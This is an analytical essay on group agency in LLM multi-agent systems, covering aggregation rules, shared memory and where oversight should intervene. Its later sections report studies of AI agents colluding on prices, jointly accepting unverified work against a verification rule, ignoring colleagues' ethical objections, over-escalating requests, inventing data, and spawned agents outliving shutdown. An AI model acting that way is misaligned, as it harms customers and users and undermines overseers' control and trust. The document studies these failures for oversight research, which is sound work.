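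The panel's verdict already requires more than the narrowest base, because it depends on the aggregation rule as well as the votes. Individualists can accept this fairly easily. List and Spiekermann themselves grant that political phenomena result from individual attitudes and behaviour, and a voting rule could be in force because of how people behave. A stored entry is harder to explain through agents' behaviour, since it can persist when no agent is running and change when no agent does anything.

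The experiments by De Marzo and colleagues show how easily a record of opinions can be mistaken for an attitude the members hold. In each group of 50 agents, a program repeatedly picked one at random, showed it the current opinions of all the others and asked for its own. The agents kept no memory of earlier rounds. When groups of Gemma 3 27B agents started evenly divided between two views about gender, they always settled on the same one. When 45 of the 50 started with the other view, virtually every group kept it. De Marzo and colleagues write that the group "remembers what the individuals have forgotten", since its eventual state depended on its history.

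An agent without memory stores no opinion between questions. The program keeps a list of the latest answers and shows it to the next agent. If we count the entries on this list as the members' attitudes, the base is narrow, and the group's memory is just the distribution of its members' opinions. If we count only what is inside the agents, the base has to be broad, because the agents are internally the same whichever side the group has settled on. The same question arises for most LLM agents that start each task afresh, since their "opinions" between tasks are just whatever the prompt and the memory will lead them to say next.

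### Two readings of the store

On one reading, the common memory is part of what the panel believes. A committee's official minutes can have the same role. If they record a decision to sell a building, the treasurer may go ahead with the sale even if half the members have forgotten the decision. On this reading, the panel believed on Monday night that the payment library was defective, and the engineer's edit changed that belief before any agent had read the new entry.

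An edit of this kind would come closer to a clean group-level intervention than any new prompt. It would still change two levels at once, because the group's belief cannot change unless the entry does. But it would be horizontally surgical, because the entry is the only thing it would change at the lower level. The engineer would change the group's attitude without intervening on any agent. The exclusion problem would remain, with the entry in place of the votes, because everything the belief causes is also an effect of the entry.

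On the other reading, the memory is only a cause of later member states. The entry is like a book in the panel's library. Replacing it may change what the agents think once they have read it, but the panel doesn't believe something just because it is stored there. The edit therefore affects the panel's attitude only after it has changed an agent's. It works just as a new prompt does, except that it may reach fewer members.

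Both readings predict the same votes on Tuesday, so a rise or fall in performance after a change in memory doesn't help us choose between them. The studies of shared memory in teams therefore mostly don't favor either reading, and other observations are more useful.

The clearest case would be an entry that guides the collective's actions without first influencing a member. Suppose the release system checks the memory and holds back any update that uses a library listed as defective. Two panels with identical agents and votes would then act differently on such an update if only one panel's memory contained the entry. On a functional account, a state that represents the library as defective and makes the collective act accordingly is a good candidate for a belief, and a narrow base leaves it out. A sceptic can still reply that the entry is a setting of the release system, like the dial on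 a thermostat.

If the entry acts only through the agents, it matters whether they defer to it. To test this, the engineer can choose a library that isolated agents consider sound and enter it in the memory as defective. The memory functions like minutes if the agents treat the entry as the panel's settled position and vote accordingly while recording their own doubts, and like a book if they weigh the entry against the code as they would any other report. The shared memory in Kostka and Chudziak's system is called a "collective knowledge base", but it is closer to a noticeboard than to minutes, because it holds messages in which agents report their observations and plans, while they keep their beliefs in a private section.

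An entry is also more plausibly part of the panel's outlook if every agent consults it before every relevant vote than if it turns up in one search out of twenty. The same is true of an entry that the panel corrects after finding contrary evidence, because attitudes are supposed to fit together. A cluttered store that contains both "sound" and "defective" does not represent the library in any particular way. The software teams that did worse with a shared memory also fit the second reading better, since an entry's effect depended on the role of the agent that happened to retrieve it.

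The comparison with minutes also raises a difficulty for the first reading. Minutes are authoritative because the committee adopted them. If a secretary later altered a line, most people would say that the record was now wrong about what the committee had decided, not that the committee had changed its mind. By the same reasoning, the engineer's overnight edit changes the record, but it doesn't change the panel's judgment until the panel accepts it. Beliefs differ from decisions, however, because they don't need anyone's approval, and someone whose memory a surgeon had altered would have the new belief. The engineer's edit therefore changes the panel's belief at once only if the entry works like a memory, whereas a panel that adopts its entries by vote has been built to work like a committee.

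## Changing the aggregation rule

A new prompt changes the input to every agent, and a new memory entry changes the input to the agents that read it. The aggregation rule operates only after the agents have answered, so an engineer can replace it without affecting any of them. If the verdict then changes, it can't be because an agent changed.

### Two verdicts from the same answers

Suppose the company wants to release an update only if its tests are adequate and it has no open security flaw. Each agent judges both conditions and favours release only if it accepts both:

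| Agent | Tests are adequate | No open security flaw | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | Yes | No | No |
| D | No | Yes | No |
| E | No | No | No |
| Majority | Yes (3–2) | Yes (3–2) | No (2–3) |

*Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) defines two procedures for such cases. Under the premise-based procedure, the group takes a majority vote on each premise and infers the conclusion. Both premises pass here, so the panel approves the update. Under the conclusion-based procedure, the members vote only on the conclusion, and the panel rejects the update.

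Legal scholars call this puzzle the doctrinal paradox. It also arose when the panel voted on correctness and urgency. In the usual version, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, which requires both a valid contract and a breach. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) credits the name to Kornhauser and Sager's 1986 work, but finds earlier versions of the puzzle from 1952 and 1922.

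To write the two rules as functions, let tᵢ = 1 if agent i accepts that the tests are adequate, and sᵢ = 1 if it accepts that there is no open flaw. Let m equal 1 if at least three of its five inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The verdict G is then:

- premise-based: G = m(t₁, …, t₅) × m(s₁, …, s₅)
- conclusion-based: G = m(t₁s₁, …, t₅s₅)

Each agent can give four different pairs of answers, so the panel has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible profiles. The premise-based rule approves 256 of them. The conclusion-based rule approves 106, all among those 256, so switching from premises to conclusions can turn an approval into a rejection but never the reverse. The rules disagree on 150 profiles, or about 15%. In the most extreme of these, the premise-based rule approves release although only one agent favours it, two object only to the tests and two object only to the security.

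### A new function instead of a new value

An engineer who switches the panel from aggregating premises to aggregating conclusions changes its verdict on this update. But the new rule fails the switch condition in Woodward's definition (IV), because the agents' answers still affect the verdict. Under the new rule, for example, the panel would have approved the update if C had seen no security flaw.

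The new rule also changes which answers could have reversed the verdict on their own. Under the premise-based rule, any one of six answers could have done so. These were the answers of A, B and C on the tests and those of A, B and D on security. Under the conclusion-based rule, only two others could have, C's on security and D's on the tests. If the engineer had instead forced the verdict to "reject", none of the ten answers could have changed it.

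Jørgensen and colleagues have a notation for this difference. They give each variable a second, "mechanism" variable, whose value is the function that determines the first. Replacing the panel's rule is a hard intervention on the mechanism variable, because the engineer decides exactly what the rule will be. But they note that a hard intervention on a mechanism can be only a soft intervention on the variable it governs. This is true of the panel, since the engineer influences the verdict without fixing it. Forcing the verdict is the special case in which the new function is constant, such as a rule that always returns "reject" regardless of the agents' answers.

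Changing the rule is horizontally surgical. Below the level of the verdict, it changes only the rule, whereas the shared prompt changed many members at once. If we understand the verdict as whatever the rule yields from the answers, the verdict changes at the same moment as the rule. The rule is then a constituent of the verdict, by the condition that Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel proved.

This assumes that the agents don't respond to the rule. In the pollution simulation by Jørgensen and colleagues, an arrow runs from each country's voting mechanism to every citizen, because citizens take the mechanism into account when they vote. The panel's agents might do the same. If C knows that the panel votes on premises, it can block the release by pretending to find the tests inadequate. Pretending would gain it nothing under the conclusion-based rule, where its vote already counts against release.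 An engineer who announces the new rule may therefore change the agents' answers as well. The engineer can avoid this by collecting the answers once and applying both rules to them.

The rule change can also affect more than one group attitude. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) points out that the conclusion-based procedure always leaves the group's judgments incomplete, which may be good enough for a court but not for aggregation problems in general. After the switch, the panel no longer has a view on the tests or on security. Suppose the company sends customers a security statement whenever the panel finds no open flaw. The new rule also stops these statements, and this effect does not depend on the verdict. The engineer could keep the two majority votes on record and still decide by the vote on the conclusion, but then the panel's judgments would be inconsistent.

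A new rule looks more promising as a way of changing a standing attitude. If "the panel's caution" means its reluctance to approve updates, the conclusion-based rule makes the panel more cautious without making any agent more cautious, because it approves fewer than half as many profiles as the premise-based rule. How much more cautious depends on how often each profile occurs. This is a group-level change in a fairly strong sense, though an individualist can still explain it completely by the agents' answers and a one-line formula.

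### Whether it is still the same panel

The exclusion argument still applies, since the rule is part of the verdict's supervenience base. But the panel's identity may also depend on the rule. List identifies a group's attitudes with configurations of members and processes, and one could hold that a group with different processes is a different group. On that view, the engineer has replaced a panel that approves the update with another panel that has the same members and rejects it, rather than changing the original panel's verdict.

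We usually consider a group the same group after its decision rule changes. A parliament that raises the majority it needs for constitutional amendments is still the same parliament, and its earlier laws remain in force. By analogy, the panel is still the same panel after a rule change if it continues to treat the earlier verdicts in its memory as its own. The case is less clear if the new rule is that agent A decides alone. The five agents and their memory are still there, but it is doubtful that A's decision is the panel's judgment.

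If the company only wants to know which rule to use, it can ignore this question and compare two panels, as a drug trial compares different patients. The question matters to someone who claims that the engineer changed the panel's mind, because that is true only if the same panel judged differently before and after the rule changed.

### Overwriting the verdict

The engineer can also leave the rule alone and change the result. Suppose the software stores the agents' answers, applies the rule, writes "approve" or "reject" in a file, and the release system reads only this file. The answers and the rule cause the record, and the engineer can alter the record while both stay the same:

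| What the engineer does | Agents' answers | Verdict that the rule yields | Stored record | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Unchanged | Approve | Approve | Ships |
| Switches to the conclusion-based rule before the count | Unchanged | Reject | Reject | Held back |
| Overwrites the record | Unchanged | Approve | Reject | Held back |

Overwriting the record can meet every clause of Woodward's original definition if the engineer locks the file so that the count can't change it, chooses the updates at random, and makes sure that only the release system reads it. This intervention needs no allowance for a supervenience base, and the exclusion argument does not apply to such a record.

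It is less certain that the record is the panel's attitude. On a functional account, there is a good case that it is, because it is the state that makes the release system act. But the agents have not changed their answers, both premises still have a majority, and a second count would produce "approve" again. If a court clerk enters the wrong judgment, officials may act on it, but we would still say that the clerk misreported the court's decision. The overwritten record seems to misreport the panel's attitude in the same way.

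A different design could reverse this. If the software deletes the answers after each count and the agents later consult the record as a precedent, the record is the only remaining state that represents the panel's conclusion. An entry that was false when written could gradually become the panel's position as later decisions build on it.

Neither description gives a holist much support. If the record is only an announcement, the engineer has not intervened on a group attitude. If the record is the attitude, the intervention is clean, but the attitude is then one line in a file, and people who doubt that groups have minds already accept that files have effects.

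### Holistic dependence on the members

List and Pettit (2008), in *Group Agency and Supervenience*, use the structure of such votes to describe how a group depends on its members. They argue that a rational group's judgment on one proposition must be a function of the members' judgments on many propositions, not just that one. They call this relation "setwise" rather than "proposition-wise" supervenience.

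To see why, suppose that C, in the premise-based panel, decides that the tests are inadequate after all. C already opposed the release, so none of the five agents has changed its opinion about the release. But the premise about the tests now fails by two votes to three, and the panel rejects the update. The agents' opinions about the release therefore don't determine the panel's verdict on it, but given the rule, their complete sets of answers do. List and Pettit think this dependence keeps group agency from being mysterious.

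*Group Agency* also infers that facts about group agents are not "readily reducible" to facts about individuals. Kurt Sylvan rejects this inference in *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012). As Sylvan reconstructs it, the argument relies on two claims. The first is that groups must often believe what few of their members personally believe. The second is that a group's belief in one proposition must often depend on members' attitudes to other propositions. Sylvan argues that the first claim does not support the inference, because a group's belief in a proposition may consist in members' attitudes to that same proposition that are weaker than personal belief. He considers the second claim ambiguous, and irrelevant to reducibility on its only true reading.

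For example, C, D and E personally oppose the release, but each might accept it as the panel's position and work on that basis. The panel's approval could then consist in all five agents accepting the release in this way, even though only two believe the release is right. The vote on the premises would explain how they came to accept it. Such a theory predicts that groups often believe what few members believe, but it still reduces the group's belief to its members' attitudes.

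This proposal suits a committee of people better than a panel whose agents stop running once they have voted, because agents that never learn the result can't accept it, even in a weak sense. But such a panel is easy to reduce more directly, since the premise-based formula gives its verdict for all 1,024 profiles. Holistic dependence makes this formula longer than the one for a simple majority vote, but the answers and the rule still determine the verdict.

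Sylvan also disputes the claim that the dependence is so holistic that nobody can predict facts about a group agent from facts about its members, calling it either false or uncontroversial. The panel supports this assessment. Anyone who knows the rule can predict the verdict from the agents' answers, so the claim is false if it covers those answers. If it covers only their opinions about the release, it is true that nobody can always predict the verdict, but individualists can accept that. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, also defends reductionism against List and Pettit, and argues that their argument relies on an unstated premise about how members' attitudes determine a group's intentions.

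List and Pettit could fairly reply that few groups have a rule as simple as the panel's. A company's position may result from several committees, informal discussion and revisions made after someone notices an inconsistency, which makes reduction difficult in practice. But this difficulty comes from the procedure's complexity, and a procedure can be just as complex when each group judgment depends on only one proposition.

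### Decision rules in language-model teams

Experiments that compare decision rules vary in how well they hold the members fixed. *Debate or Vote* (2025) formally distinguishes majority voting from debate. In majority voting, a function takes the agents' initial answers and returns the team's answer. In debate, the agents first exchange messages for several rounds, which can change their answers before the count.

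*Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) holds individual preferences completely fixed by giving them as numbers in the prompt. Two users rate five options, and a language model recommends one for both. Suppose the ratings are 10 and 3 for one restaurant and 6 and 6 for another. A rule that maximizes the total picks the first, and a rule that protects the less satisfied user picks the second. Du selected ratings on which these two rules disagree and tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. When told which rule to use, the models applied it correctly in all 1,500 trials. When the users let the models choose how to combine the ratings, the models always recommended an option but differed in how often they chose the one each rule would pick.

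The same ratings can therefore lead to different joint choices depending on which model combines them, even though every model can follow either rule. When users did not say how to combine their ratings, the models still recommended a single option in 93% to 98% of cases.

A majority vote gives every answer the same weight, although some models are better than others and some tend to make mistakes together. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces two aggregation rules that use these differences. They consistently outperformed standard methods on language-model benchmarks and in a healthcare application. Neither rule requires retraining, so the teams improved without any change to their members.

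An aggregation rule can also be a language model itself. Sheshanarayana and Magar (2026), in *DiscernBench*, gave three specialist agents 2,400 requests based on real incident reports, from fields such as aviation and emergency management. The specialists considered policy, hidden harm and the need for oversight, and each recommended cooperating, refusing or escalating the request to a higher authority. A fourth agent, the "Final Responder", then made the decision. Sheshanarayana and Magar also calculated what a simple majority of the specialists would have decided. "Over-escalation" is the share of requests escalated among those that the team should have handled itself:

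| Model | Over-escalation: responder | Over-escalation: majority | Accuracy: responder | Accuracy: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 45.7% | 15.3% | 57.4% | 67.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 46.0% | 17.4% | 48.0% | 55.5% |
| Phi-4 | 41.9% | 22.0% | 59.9% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 0% | 53.3% | 49.3% |

The comparison is not exact, because the majority figures use the specialists' initial recommendations and leave out ties (263 of 2,400 cases for Mistral), whereas the responder decided every case and saw the specialists' revised recommendations after a disagreement. Revision explains little of the gap for Phi-4, whose responder still over-escalated 42.8% of the time when it saw only the initial recommendations. The gain in accuracy is less certain. On the cases where specialists disagreed, and with a fixed rule for ties, the responder was more accurate than the majority for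 all eight models, by 2.5 percentage points for Mistral and 9.3 for Phi-4.

The responder also reads the request, so replacing it with a vote count changes the aggregation rule and also removes a fourth judgment of the request. The responder favors some recommendations over others, and which ones it favors depends on the model. With Mistral, it followed a lone recommendation to escalate in 69.8% of cases and a lone recommendation to cooperate in 0.2%. With Qwen-2.5-7B, it followed 89.6% of lone refusals, and with Llama-3.2-3B, 80.5% of lone recommendations to cooperate. A majority vote would have followed none of them. Nobody wrote these rules down, so Sheshanarayana and Magar could discover them only by comparing the responder's decisions with the recommendations it received.

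Other experiments change the conversation along with the rule. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared four voting protocols with three consensus protocols in teams of three Llama 3 agents, and changed nothing else in the set-up. With the 8B model, voting scored 13.2 percentage points higher on average across three reasoning tasks, and consensus scored 2.8 points higher across three knowledge tasks. The difference varied considerably between the reasoning tasks. On murder mysteries, voting scored 54.8% and consensus 28.4%, but on another task the difference was only 0.2 points. The voting averages exclude approval voting, which failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases because the agents tended to approve every answer.

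One consensus protocol requires agreement from more than 50% of the agents, and another requires more than 66%. In a team of three, both thresholds mean two agents. The two protocols' scores still differed by up to 3.5 points on a single task, which suggests caution about the small advantage of consensus on knowledge tasks.

The protocols also affected how long the agents talked, with consensus teams stopping after 1.42 rounds on average and voting teams after 3.38. The agents may therefore have held different opinions by the end, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference in results came from the counting rule. *L-MAD* (2026) found a similar problem in legal reasoning. Consensus generally did better than voting with models of 30 billion parameters or more, while voting did significantly better with models of 8 billion. The proposed explanation is that smaller models under pressure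 to agree tend to adopt the first or dominant line of reasoning, even when it is wrong. If so, the consensus protocol hurts their performance by changing the agents' opinions. To isolate the effect of the counting rule, an experimenter would have to let the agents finish one discussion and then apply each rule to the same final answers.

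## Where oversight of AI collectives should aim

Suppose the panel keeps approving updates that expose customers' data. The company could retrain or replace the agents one by one, edit the prompt or memory they share, or change the rules and incentives they work under together. It could also leave the panel alone and check each approved update before release. Any of these might stop the harm, so the company has to decide where to intervene.

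### The case for each target

Individualists start with the members because most other changes work through them. A new prompt, a corrected memory entry or a fine makes no difference unless some agent then acts differently, although a new aggregation rule or a block on releases can. Errors also usually start with one agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites a study of teams with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the best predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

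Official security advice also focuses a good deal on individual agents. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, summarizes recommendations from the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies. The agencies advise organizations to give each agent its own identity and only the access it needs, and warn that failures can cascade through complex systems.

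The usual reply is that safe members can form an unsafe collective. In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) call a risk emergent if it meets three conditions: tests of single models cannot reveal it, it arises from the structure and dynamics of interaction, and it makes the system less safe, reliable or accountable. They consider controls on individual models necessary but insufficient. They offer a conceptual account and leave experiments for later work. Their account is also compatible with individualism, since a harmful outcome can result entirely from what the members do even when testing them separately would not reveal it.

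In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compared organizations of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics. Ten were requests to an AI consultancy for advice, one was a request to a software team for a news recommendation system, and one was a request for a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. With Claude Opus 4.1, the organizations achieved more for the business than a single agent did but scored lower on ethics. In the consultancy, agents with narrow tasks ignored emails from colleagues who raised ethical concerns, then stopped writing to those colleagues.

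Shen and colleagues then replaced the model behind every agent with Opus 4.5. Ethics scores run from 0 to 1:

| Setting | Organization minus single agent, Opus 4.1 | Organization minus single agent, Opus 4.5 | Single agent's gain from the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.066 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.024 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.213 |

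An individualist can cite the first two rows, where a better model almost closed the gap. The organization's structure made little difference across 90 versions of the consultancy. But single agents hardly improved in those two settings, so nobody could have predicted the organizations' improvement by testing agents alone. In the news task, single agents improved the most and the gap stayed the same. Changing the members can therefore work even when testing them separately is a poor way to choose the change. Shen and colleagues found no general gap with two GPT models, so the problem is not universal.

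One edit to a shared input reaches every agent, which makes shared inputs an attractive place to intervene. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) cites evidence that small differences in a prompt can substantially change how far LLM agents raise prices above the competitive level. A shared store can also make an error persist. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment in which four agents from different companies organized an event. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with the list's name. The agents took the file as proof that the list existed and searched for it for four days, although humans repeatedly told them there was no such list. The group's mix of models did not prevent this. A record of which agent had created the file, and on what evidence, would have helped expose the mistake.

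The most ambitious proposals concern rules and incentives. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that humans routinely do, will first appear as a network of less capable agents. They propose to make such a network safe mainly by designing the market in which its agents trade. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with redundant entries makes searching harder for the others, so the market could charge it a fee that rises with the redundancy. They argue that visible transactions may be easier to regulate than the opaque internal processes of a single powerful system. Because no one measure is likely to be enough, they also want every agent to be individually aligned, and they add monitoring and legal regulation. Several layers of protection are better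 than one only if they don't all fail for the same reasons, and nobody has tested the whole scheme.

An overseer who checks the output can catch a problem without knowing what went wrong inside the system. Reid and colleagues recommend comparing the system's final output with the user's original task, as well as checking that each agent did its part. But checking the output catches a problem only at the end, and agents can produce work faster than people can review it. Tired reviewers may then approve almost everything.

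### A criterion for choosing

Interventionism offers a way to compare these targets. An overseer wants to find a variable X whose manipulation changes a harmful outcome Y. Three further properties make X a good target:

- **Reliability.** The overseer can often change X in several ways, and they should all affect Y similarly. Otherwise the manipulation is ambiguous.
- **Specificity.** Changing X should affect Y without disturbing much else. Shutting the panel down prevents harmful releases, but it also prevents useful ones.
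- **Robustness to replacement.** The effect should persist when developers update a model or swap an agent. This is realization-insensitivity applied to the question of who the members are.

These properties can conflict. A fix for one agent may be very specific but stop working when the company replaces that agent, while a shutdown works whoever the members are but also stops the group's useful work. The overseer must also have access to the target. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems run by one organization, systems in which several organizations follow agreed rules, and systems with no common authority. A company can rewrite its own panel's prompt but not those of its competitors' agents.

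The criterion doesn't favour group-level or member-level variables as such. Under it, how much fat-handedness matters depends on what the overseer wants. An overseer who only wants to prevent harm can accept an intervention that works by two routes at once, but one who wants to know which half of an expensive programme to keep has to separate the routes.

### Halting a system and swapping its members

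Many decisions don't require a view on whether groups really have attitudes. To halt the panel, for example, the company must stop its agents and disconnect the release system, whether or not the panel has a judgment of its own. One practical difficulty is that an agent may have started other agents, which can keep running after it stops. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that coordinating agents pass on any shutdown signal, and that agents expire after a set time in case the signal fails. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic circuit breakers for markets of agents, which could slow down particular agents or pause all non-essential activity, depending on the danger.

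The question is harder to avoid when predicting what a collective will do after its members change. Suppose the company replaces three of the panel's five agents. The panel's caution may disappear if it depends only on the agents' own dispositions, but it may survive even the replacement of all five if it depends mostly on the shared memory and the aggregation rule. Someone who thinks of the panel as an agent with a lasting character may expect the caution to persist, while a sceptic will want to examine the new agents. Both need to know which facts determine the panel's caution, and they can find out by swapping agents in a copy of the panel, without agreeing on whether the caution is real.

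### A prohibition compared with sanctions

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between a shared instruction and enforced rules, in an experiment on market collusion. LLM agents ran two firms that sold the same two products in a Cournot market, where firms decide how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. In every round, each agent saw its own notes and up to 30 previous rounds of prices, quantities and profits, then chose how much of each product to make. The agents could not message each other, but they could still divide the market if each firm concentrated on a different product.

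GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played against a copy of itself and against each of the others, which makes six configurations. Each configuration ran 15 times under each of three conditions, for a total of 90 runs per condition:

- In the ungoverned condition, the agents' only instruction was to maximize profit.
- In the prohibition condition, every prompt also contained a fixed text that banned collusion, market division and the restriction of output, and warned of possible monitoring.
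- In the sanctions condition, a program looked for signs of collusion in the firms' output. It could warn a firm, fine it 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspend it. Firms that changed their behaviour could recover their good standing.

The sanctions are supposed to work even on a firm that cares only about profit. Let *p* be the probability that evidence of collusion triggers a penalty, *S* the expected loss from the penalty, and Δπ the extra profit per round from collusion. Collusion doesn't pay if

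*pS* ≥ Δπ.

For example, if dividing the market earns a firm an extra $300 a round and the program has a 50% chance of acting on it, the expected loss has to be at least $600.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured collusion by its results, using the concentration of each product's sales (the sum of the firms' squared market shares) and each firm's specialization (how unevenly it divided its output between products). They compared both measures with their levels at the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, where neither firm could earn more by changing only its own output. A run is in collusion tier 0 if neither measure exceeds its equilibrium level. It is in tier 4, or "severe", if concentration is more than 80% above its equilibrium level, specialization is more than 150% above its own, or both exceed somewhat lower thresholds.

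| | Ungoverned | Prohibition | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Mean excess concentration | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Mean excess specialization (more specialized firm) | 137% | 125% | 27% |

The prohibition made little difference on average, while the sanctions reduced every measure considerably. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs, so the agents were responding to more than a distant threat. The changes in mean tier for each configuration show how reliable the two interventions were:

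| Configuration | Mean tier when ungoverned | Change with prohibition | Change with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | −0.80 | −1.67 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | +0.67 | −0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | −0.07 | −0.87 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | −0.13 | −1.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | +0.07 | −1.20 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | −0.20 | −1.33 |

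The same prohibition lowered the tier by 0.80 for Grok-4 Fast and raised it by 0.67 for GPT-5 Mini. Each difference has a standard error of roughly 0.4, given 15 runs per configuration and condition and a standard deviation of about one tier, so chance may explain part of it. The sanctions lowered the tier in all six configurations, by between 0.86 and 1.73. The test that treats each configuration as one observation gives p = 0.031, the lowest value it can give with six.

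By the criterion above, the sanctions were the more reliable target, and they worked for different combinations of models. But no firm changed its model during a run, so the experiment doesn't show whether the sanctions would still work if one did.

It is also unclear whether the tiers measure collusion. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that collusion depends on firms' strategies rather than on outcomes. Two firms that both charge high prices form a cartel only if each would punish the other for undercutting it, and prices alone cannot show whether it would. Neither can the tiers, which are defined by concentration and specialization. The program also based its sanctions on these two quantities, so firms may have learned to keep them low while restricting output in other ways. Total profit was 16% lower than in the ungoverned condition, but the fines probably account for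 part of that, so it is unclear how much customers would have gained.

The comparison may also favour the sanctions. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tried several versions of the sanctions and chose one that worked well before collecting new runs for the results, but they used a single fixed text for the prohibition.

### Notices and fines

More seriously, the sanctions condition also changed the prompts. In every round, each agent received a notice listing the monitored behaviour, its own and its rival's status, and any penalties. The notices for firms under review or penalty also included the advice "Diversify across commodities; avoid durable market division/specialisation." An agent that follows this advice lowers its firm's specialization directly, even if the fines don't influence it. The manipulation is therefore fat-handed, because it changed both the firms' incentives and the text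 the agents read, and either change could have lowered the tier.

The prohibition only partly controls for this. It also included a warning against specializing and had little effect, so advice alone probably doesn't explain the whole result. But it gave no feedback, whereas a firm might learn from a notice that it needed two more clean rounds for relief. Regular feedback could change an agent's behaviour even if no money were at stake.

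Two further conditions would separate the notices from the penalties, by the same logic as the two-by-two design for prompts:

| | No penalties | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| **No notices** | Ungoverned: 3.10 | Not tested |
| **Notices** | Not tested | Sanctions: 1.82 |

In the notices-only condition, the same program would watch the market and send the same notices, but nobody would deduct money. To keep agents from discovering the bluff, the experimenters would have to show profits before fines in both conditions with notices. In the penalties-only condition, agents would see their profits fall without explanation. If notices alone brought the tier close to 1.82, the fines would be largely unnecessary. If neither worked alone, the fines would work only with the notices, and asking how much each contributed would make no sense. A version of the notices without the advice to diversify would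 show whether agents were responding to their status or just following instructions.

A later experiment comes close to this design in a different setting. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had agents work in pairs. Each agent tested a supplied piece of code for bugs, and then accepted or rejected its partner's testing. A rule required each agent to see its partner's complete log before accepting the work, but the logs never fitted through the channel between them. Agents therefore had to reject everything to obey the rule, while a reward for correct verdicts usually favoured accepting. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive if both agents accepted anyway. Once a pair had done this twice, Cahyono saved its history and continued it under different conditions, with 15 histories for each of three models. The table gives the share of later episodes that were collusive:

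| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Unexplained fine | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Fine with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |

The unexplained fine had no significant effect on any of the models. Adding a message that named the violation made a large difference for GPT-6-Luna and a much smaller one for the others. This is a reason to suspect that the notices caused much of the effect in the Cournot market, though Cahyono didn't test the message without the fine. The fine was also weak. It took 10 points from an agent, the same as the reward for a correct verdict, so an agent that accepted sound work was no worse off than if it had rejected it.

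Fines also had little effect in a pricing game. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) measures collusion on a scale from 0 (competitive profits) to 1 (monopoly profits). Two agents based on a small DeepSeek model scored 0.44 when told only to maximize profit, and 0.39 when another agent, the "Warden", imposed fines. A notice that their behaviour would be monitored brought the score to 0.28 without any fines, but the results varied too much between runs to rank the two measures. The Warden's fines came to only a few percent of profits, compared with 35% or more of a round's profit in the Cournot experiment, so the size of the fines, rather than the type of market, may explain why the two results differ.

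The same work contains some of the best evidence for intervening on members. The researchers compared reasoning that had led to more collusion with reasoning that had led to less, and used the difference to adjust the model's internal activity as it generated text. This brought the score down to 0.01. Adjusting only some of the agents also worked, though less well. Instructing the agents to avoid collusion lowered the firms' profits but raised the average price from $1.67 to $1.90, leaving both firms and customers worse off. Overseers could not have relied on reading the agents' reasoning either, because another model judged it about equally likely to be collusive whether the adjustment had made the agents compete or collude. The researchers conclude that regulators should certify agents by their behaviour in realistic markets before firms may use them. This would mean testing each agent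 while it interacts with others.

### Replacing members and repairing the cause

Cahyono also tested what happens when a colluding agent leaves. Wiping one agent's memory in effect replaced it with a newcomer, and wiping both memories replaced the pair. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted unverified work, for GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek and Gemini in that order:

| Agents that keep their memory | Reward stops | Reward continues |
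|---|---|---|
| Both | 78%, 100%, 100% | 78%, 100%, 97% |
| One | 0%, 0%, 0% | 33%, 79%, 49% |
| Neither | 0%, 0%, 0% | 12%, 79%, 16% |

Stopping the reward was not enough to end the pair's collusion while both agents remembered their past. Replacing one agent after the reward stopped did end it, because the newcomer always obeyed the rule. But the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts. An overseer who looked only at the pair would have thought the problem was solved, even though the remaining agent could bring its habit to its next team.

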